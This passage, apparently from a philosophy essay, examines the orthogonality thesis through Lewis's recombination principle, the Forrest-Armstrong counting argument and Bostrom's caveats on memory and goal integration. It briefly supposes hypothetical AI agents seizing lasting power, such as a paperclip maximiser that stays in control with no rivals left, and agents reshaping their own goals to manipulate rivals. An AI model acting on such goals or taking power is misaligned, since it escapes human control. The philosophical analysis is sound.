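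The essay calls this last possibility the strongest objection. It answers that even an agent with no rivals left must repair itself, control its descendants and guard against surprises, all of which require intelligence. That seems true, but an agent can do these things for the sake of making paperclips. Even if it is somewhat inefficient, it stays in power because no competitor is left to replace it.

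One reader doubted that competition favours great intelligence. Ants do very well with little of it, and small programs that copied themselves using few resources and took useful techniques from one another might outcompete a few very clever agents. The author replied that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Other critics thought the essay attacked a claim nobody had made. They read even Yudkowsky's strong orthogonality thesis as a claim about what someone who thoroughly understood intelligence could design from scratch, not a claim that all goals are equally likely to emerge when minds grow and compete.

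The essay names findings that would count against it, including that increasingly capable models keep the literal targets of their training through major changes in how they understand the world, or that systems able to modify themselves protect arbitrary goals they have inherited. Experiments on emergent misalignment test neither, because researchers change the model's behaviour from outside and the model has no opportunity to reflect on its aims and decide whether to keep them.

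## "Size and shape permitting" and the limits on which goals fit which minds

Lewis and Bostrom both allow exceptions. Lewis holds that anything can coexist with anything else, "size and shape permitting", and Bostrom claims only that "more or less" any goal can go with "more or less" any level of intelligence. Qualifications like these can limit a claim or make it empty. A shop that promises to deliver "weather permitting" still has to deliver in good weather, but it would have no obligation if the condition were "unless we decide not to". To judge the two claims, we need to know what the exceptions are, and whether we can recognise one without already knowing what is possible.

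### One world with room for all the others

A thing that filled an infinite three-dimensional space would leave no room for a dragon. The two could coexist only in a larger spacetime, perhaps one with a fourth spatial dimension. If there were always a larger spacetime, Lewis's proviso would never exclude anything. But a 1984 argument by Peter Forrest and David Armstrong seems to show that Lewis needs a limit somewhere. Bricker's *All Worlds in One* (2018) reconstructs the argument and the dispute that followed.

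Suppose that any possible things can coexist in one world, however many or large they are. Lewis's worlds are themselves things, so some world, which Lewis called the big world, must contain non-overlapping duplicates of all the worlds. Let K be the number of electrons in the big world. Anything can also exist without anything else, so for every nonempty collection of these electrons, there is a world rather like the big world in which only the electrons in that collection remain. There are 2^K − 1 such worlds, each with at least one electron. The big world contains a separate duplicate of each, so it must have at least 2^K − 1 electrons. This is a contradiction, because it has K electrons and 2^K − 1 is larger than K whenever K is more than 1.

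Three electrons form seven collections: three of one electron, three of two, and one of all three. The seven corresponding worlds have 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 12 electrons between them, so a world with three electrons would need at least twelve. The gap is larger if we start with twelve electrons, which form 4,095 collections whose worlds have 24,576 electrons between them.

Making K infinite does not avoid the problem, even though an infinite world can contain a duplicate of itself as one of its parts. For example, if history repeated itself forever from some first epoch, the world minus that epoch would be exactly like the whole. But Cantor's theorem applies to infinite numbers too. Suppose someone could assign each electron a different collection of electrons, with no collection left over. Consider the collection of all electrons that do not belong to the collection assigned to them. It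 must be assigned to some electron, and that electron belongs to it if and only if it does not. This is a contradiction, so there are always more collections than electrons.

Besides unlimited recombination, the argument assumes that the electrons in a world have some definite number, that deleting electrons always leaves a possible world, and that deleting different collections of them leaves different worlds. Without this last assumption, there would not be 2^K − 1 worlds to duplicate.

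### Lewis's limit and its critics

Forrest and Armstrong took Lewis to accept unlimited recombination, and concluded that there is neither a set nor an aggregate of all possible worlds. Lewis believed in both, so he took the argument to refute unlimited recombination instead. He said that he did not accept that principle and that "there is no strong reason why I should". He held that things can coexist only if they fit into some possible spacetime. If no possible spacetime can hold duplicates of all the worlds at once, then no big world contains them all, and the contradiction does not arise.

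The proviso "size and shape permitting" commits Lewis to a limit on the size of worlds. Any particular limit looks as arbitrary as a rule that no world can contain both a dragon and a unicorn. If a world can contain a given number of things, it is hard to see why it could not contain a few more, or the next larger infinity of them.

Daniel Nolan argued that Lewis did not need the limit. In *Recombination unbound* (1996), he rejects the arguments of Lewis and of Forrest and Armstrong, though he grants that a related argument is a challenge. According to Bricker, Nolan saw that different collections of electrons need not give different worlds. Suppose that the three electrons are exactly alike and equally far apart. A world that keeps only the first is then just like a world that keeps only the second. A single one-electron world is enough for both, unless two worlds can differ only in which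 individuals they contain, which Lewis denied. So there are only three worlds to duplicate, with one, two and three electrons, which makes six electrons in all.

Six is still too many, but the result is now different for infinite cases. If the big world has as many electrons as there are whole numbers, the worlds to duplicate have one electron, two, three and so on, plus one world with infinitely many. Together, these worlds contain only as many electrons as there are whole numbers, so their duplicates fit. The example requires a strange geometry, since ordinary space has room for only four points that are all the same distance from one another, but it still shows that the contradiction does not follow from recombination alone.

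Dropping the limit creates another problem, because there are then too many possible things to form a set, even leaving out sets themselves. Sider (2009), in *Williamson's Many Necessary Existents*, sets out the simplest version of Nolan's argument for this. If there is no limit, then for every number, however large, some world contains that many things. Suppose there were a set of all possible things other than sets. It would have some size, and we could pick a larger number. Some world would contain that many things, and all of them would belong to the set, which is impossible. Nolan accepts that there are also too many possible worlds to form a set.

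In *A better Principle of Recombination?*, Schwarz is reluctant to accept this consequence because philosophers use sets of possible worlds and functions on them for many purposes, including theories of meaning. He also doubts that Lewis's limit is as mysterious as Nolan thought. Anyone who believes that all possible individuals form a set already accepts a limit, because no property could have more instances than the set has members.

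Bricker agrees with Nolan about the gap in the argument, but thinks we can fill it. Suppose possible particles come in many kinds, so that the three particles in a world could all be of different kinds. Then all seven collections leave different worlds, and we need twelve particles again. Worlds can also differ in their structure, such as the number and order of their moments of time. Bricker argues that there are enough possible structures to restore the contradiction even if all particles are alike. Denying that the worlds form a set doesn't help either, because he can restate the argument without mentioning sets.

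Bricker also has a quicker argument that involves no counting. He thinks any part of any world could have been replaced by something unlike anything in that world. If so, no world contains duplicates of everything possible, and there is no big world. Lewis did not accept the premise. He allowed that there might be an "especially rich" world to which nothing is alien, although he saw no reason to think we live in it.

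Bricker holds that recombination does not itself limit size. It implies that any things can coexist in any arrangement that fits in some possible spacetime, but which spacetimes are possible is a separate question. In his *Postscript to "Principles of Plenitude"* (2016), he uses this distinction against Efird and Stoneham, who argue in *What is the principle of recombination?* that the principle needs no restrictions. Their principle is about things in spatiotemporal arrangements, so it is unrestricted only if there is an arrangement for any things whatever. Bricker thinks they assume this without noticing.

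The same distinction applies to very small worlds. If you could have existed alone, without even empty space around you, there could have been a spacetime exactly your size and shape. Such a spacetime may be possible, but Bricker thinks we cannot learn this from recombination alone.

Without some account of which spacetimes are possible, this would only move the arbitrary limit elsewhere. Bricker proposes that a structure is possible if it has played an explanatory role in our theories of the actual world, or if it is a natural generalisation of structures that have. Three-dimensional space has played such a role, so space with any finite number of dimensions is possible as a natural generalisation of it. He concludes that for every size a set can have, some world has that many smallest parts, so there is no largest world. But the worlds altogether are too many to form a set, and no single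 world is that large, so none can contain duplicates of them all. Bricker limits the size of each world in this way because he holds that mathematical structures represent the structures of worlds, and that every mathematical structure is built on a set. He adds an assumption about the size of reality as a whole, which he admits he does not know how to defend as true. According to Bricker, Lewis too was willing by 1991 to allow that the worlds do not form a set and that there is no upper bound on their size.

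John Hawthorne and Gabriel Uzquiano raised a further difficulty. If any number of things, such as angels, can share a single point, a limit on the size of spacetime does not limit how many things can coexist. Bricker answers that how many things share a point is also a matter of structure, so whatever settles which structures are possible will also settle how many things can share a point.

None of this affects ordinary minds, because brains and computers have finitely many parts. In *Truthmaking and Analytic Combinatorialism*, Schwarz claims that recombination is true by virtue of meaning for finitely many duplicates of finitely many things, and he is unsure only about some infinite cases. Even if that claim is too strong, the dispute over Lewis's proviso is about worlds far larger than any machine we might want to describe. The limits Bostrom had in mind apply to much smaller systems.

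### How much memory a goal needs

Bostrom gives three reasons for the qualification "more or less". Very complex motivations require memory, so a very unintelligent system might be unable to have them. Motivations might also need to be integrated with an agent's decision-making to count as its own, and this integration takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not remain intelligent for very long.

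In 2012 Bostrom called these constraints weak. In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), Lincoln Cannon (not the Cannon who wrote with Müller) noticed that the corresponding passage of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had dropped the word "weak". Cannon thinks the constraints are strong, because limited memory and processing power exclude innumerable purposes too complex for an agent to comprehend. He argues that, strictly speaking, such qualifications defeat the claim that intelligence and goals are independent.

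The memory needed to store a goal can grow exponentially with the number of things the goal concerns. A panel of twenty on/off switches has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible settings. The simplest sort of goal divides these settings into those that satisfy it and those that do not. If the division follows no pattern, an agent with the goal has to store a separate yes or no for each setting. This takes 1,048,576 bits, or about 131 kilobytes, which is very little for a modern computer. But each further switch doubles the requirement, so a panel of sixty switches would require 2^60 bits, or about 144 petabytes, enough to fill 144,000 one-terabyte drives.

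A machine of fixed size can therefore hold almost none of the mathematically possible goals. Three switches have eight settings, so there are 2^8 = 256 yes-or-no goals about them. Four bits of memory have sixteen states, so a machine with only those four bits to distinguish one goal from another can hold at most sixteen of the 256. With sixty switches and a terabyte of memory, you would have to halve the number of possible goals more than a billion billion times to get down to the number the machine can hold.

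Cannon is right about the numbers, but the goals the machine cannot hold are unusual. "Every switch on" takes no more memory to store for sixty switches than for twenty, and neither does "an even number of switches on". A goal takes up 144 petabytes only if no rule is shorter than the complete list of answers. Such a list would look like a very long series of coin tosses, and nobody could state it in a lifetime. The goals that people worry about, such as making paperclips or counting grains of sand, have short descriptions. A full description of what human beings care about would be much longer, but it would still fit in a human brain.

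Having a lot of memory also doesn't make a system intelligent. Suppose we connect the 144,000 drives to a simple program that flips switches at random until it reaches a setting marked "yes". If this system has a goal at all, the goal is extremely complex, yet the system has no skill at planning. A brilliant planner running on a laptop would not have enough memory to store that goal. A shortage of memory therefore rules out complex goals for small systems, whether or not they are intelligent, but not for large unintelligent ones.

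Pairing goals freely with levels of intelligence does not require the agent to be small. If a goal is too long for one machine to store, we can describe a larger machine. The full list for three hundred switches would not fit in the observable universe even if every atom stored one bit. But Bostrom's thesis is about logical possibility, and some possible spacetimes presumably have room for the list.

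For some goals, however, no larger world would help. Suppose a world consists of three switches, some of which make up an agent. The world has eight possible states, so a patternless goal about the state of the whole world takes eight bits to store, but the world contains only three. In a world with a million switches, the shortfall is far greater, because there are 2^1,000,000 states. Adding parts to a world always adds many more possibilities than parts. An agent can have goals about everything in its world, such as that there should be as many paperclips as possible, but only if their descriptions are short enough to fit into part of it.

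The integration constraint is different because a goal can be easy to store but hard to act on. "Leave the board in a position from which White can force a win" is a single sentence, but for many chess positions nobody has worked out whether White can. A chess program can still have this goal if its estimates are good enough to guide its moves. A program that stored the sentence but never used it to choose a move would not have the goal, however much memory it had. Integration therefore requires a minimum amount of processing, which depends on how well the agent must be able to tell success from failure.

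### Goals that undermine themselves

A superintelligence has enough memory and processing power to want to be stupid, but it may use them to make itself stupid. Cannon adds that purposes can also undermine themselves indirectly. For example, a machine that wanted the world to use as little electricity as possible might switch itself off.

But in each case, the agent has both the intelligence and the goal, at least for a while. It may keep both permanently if it cannot act on the goal. A mind that wanted to be stupid could remain highly intelligent, with its goal frustrated, for as long as its makers repaired it every night.

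In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), Häggström looks for contradictions in goals that refer to themselves, one of four possible problems he considers for Bostrom's views. Some of these goals are impossible to achieve. Someone whose only desire is to have no desires cannot satisfy it while she still has it. But she can have the desire, just as someone can want to find the largest prime number. Unachievable goals are therefore not counterexamples to the claim that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence.

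Whether a combination can last often depends on the agent's surroundings. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, therefore distinguish two versions of the thesis:

- Strong orthogonality: in any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal.
- Weak orthogonality: for more or less any level of intelligence and any final goal, there is some environment in which they are compatible.

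(Yudkowsky's "strong" thesis is a different one, about how difficult it is to build an agent with a given goal.)

They argue that the strong version is false, because an agent may have reason to change its goals when other agents can observe them. Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies. It openly changes itself so that it hates green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to spite it, which is what it wanted before the change. More realistically, an agent may give itself a strong aversion to breaking promises so that others will trust it.

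How far this goes depends on the competition. Miller and colleagues think that an agent has no need to change if it is by far the most powerful. If it has a few powerful neighbours, it will probably make some modifications, which will depend partly on its intelligence. In the extreme case, many equally advanced agents fight over scarce resources, and the slightest disadvantage is fatal. Let *p* be the share of an agent's concern devoted to influencing others favourably, for instance by being a reliable ally. If a higher *p* brings more resources, each agent has to raise *p* to keep up, and *p* approaches 1, so a paperclip maximiser that survives has almost stopped caring about paperclips. The agents might all do better if they agreed to keep *p* low, but each would be tempted to cheat.

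Even if this would happen, it counts against the strong thesis only if "compatible" means that the agent would keep its goal. Miller and colleagues do not dispute that an intelligent agent could start out caring only about paperclips. When they published the paper in a journal, they added "Strong" before "Orthogonality" in the title, and they state in the published abstract that their analysis does not weaken the arguments about the risks of advanced AI.

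Recombination can support at most the weak thesis, because it guarantees that some world contains a given arrangement, not that the arrangement would last. For Lewis, what happens later is distinct from what happened earlier, so we could follow a duplicate of the mind that wants to be stupid with another duplicate, and so on for a million years, and the mind would never get any stupider. But it would never do anything about its wish either, and if a desire is whatever plays the role of a desire, a state that never leads to any attempt may not be one. The mind whose makers repair it every night is a better example of an intelligent mind that goes on wanting to be stupid, because it keeps trying.

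### Limits that depend only on cost

So some limits are a matter of resources, and others depend on what the goal is about. This suggests that a limit is a harmless exception if it excludes a goal only because of the memory and processing the goal requires, and would exclude any other goal that required as much.

We can apply the criterion by reversing a goal. If the goal is stored as a list of yes-or-no settings, switching every setting gives a list that takes up the same amount of memory. If it is stored as a short description, we need only put "not" in front of it. So a limit on memory cannot allow one mind to want people to flourish while preventing another mind of the same size from wanting them not to. Someone who thinks that great intelligence brings decent goals needs a limit that allows the first goal and rules out the second.

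Bostrom's caveat about memory passes the test. So does the one about integration, since a program that can estimate whether White is winning can use the same estimates to try to lose. The minimum ability an agent needs to represent its goal also passes, because an animal that cannot understand beautiful proofs well enough to want them cannot want there to be none either. This minimum varies with the subject only because some subjects are harder to understand, as mathematical beauty is harder to understand than warmth.

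Researchers can build this kind of neutrality into formal definitions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a bounded agent by the maximum depth of the goals it can handle (roughly, how many steps they involve) and by how far its chance of success may fall short of the best possible agent's. Any goal within that depth counts, whatever it is about. But someone gives the agent these goals, so the definition describes the agent's skill and not what it ultimately wants.

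The wish to be stupid fails the test, since a mind that wanted to be clever would not face the same limit. But this caveat also seems harmless, because the combination can still occur, even if only for a limited time. The test is therefore too strict for limits on duration, and we should apply it only to limits on what an agent can want at all.

Besides passing the test, the exceptions must leave most of the goals that we want to ask about. If no possible mind had room for more than one bit of goal, the limit would treat all subjects alike, but hardly any goals would be left. The memory caveat meets this requirement, since any machine that could plausibly count as superintelligent has room for a sentence about paperclips. If anything, the caveat counts against the hope that intelligence will bring good values, because simple goals fit into minds of every size, whereas goals as complicated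 as ours need more room.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) proposes a different kind of limit. It argues that intelligence evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. On this view, evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", and stories about paperclip maximisers are highly unrealistic. This limit has nothing to do with the resources a goal requires, and it fails the test of reversal because it favours goals that serve survival over their opposites. But it applies to the minds that evolution is likely to produce, and would threaten free pairing only if nothing could be intelligent without having evolved, or without having the values that evolution favours. Lewis's presumption against ascribing a basic craving for a saucer of mud also fails the test, because there is nothing strange about wanting to avoid mud. It does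 little damage to free pairing as long as other evidence can outweigh it.

If it became a strict rule, a defender of orthogonality could not just add it to the exceptions that "more or less" already covers. Nor could they add a proof that very intelligent agents must care about morality. Allowing such exceptions would reduce the thesis to the claim that great intelligence can be combined with any goal it does not exclude. Everyone accepts that claim, including those who think great intelligence excludes every goal but one. The memory caveat avoids this problem because we can work out how many bits a goal takes without first deciding which minds are possible.
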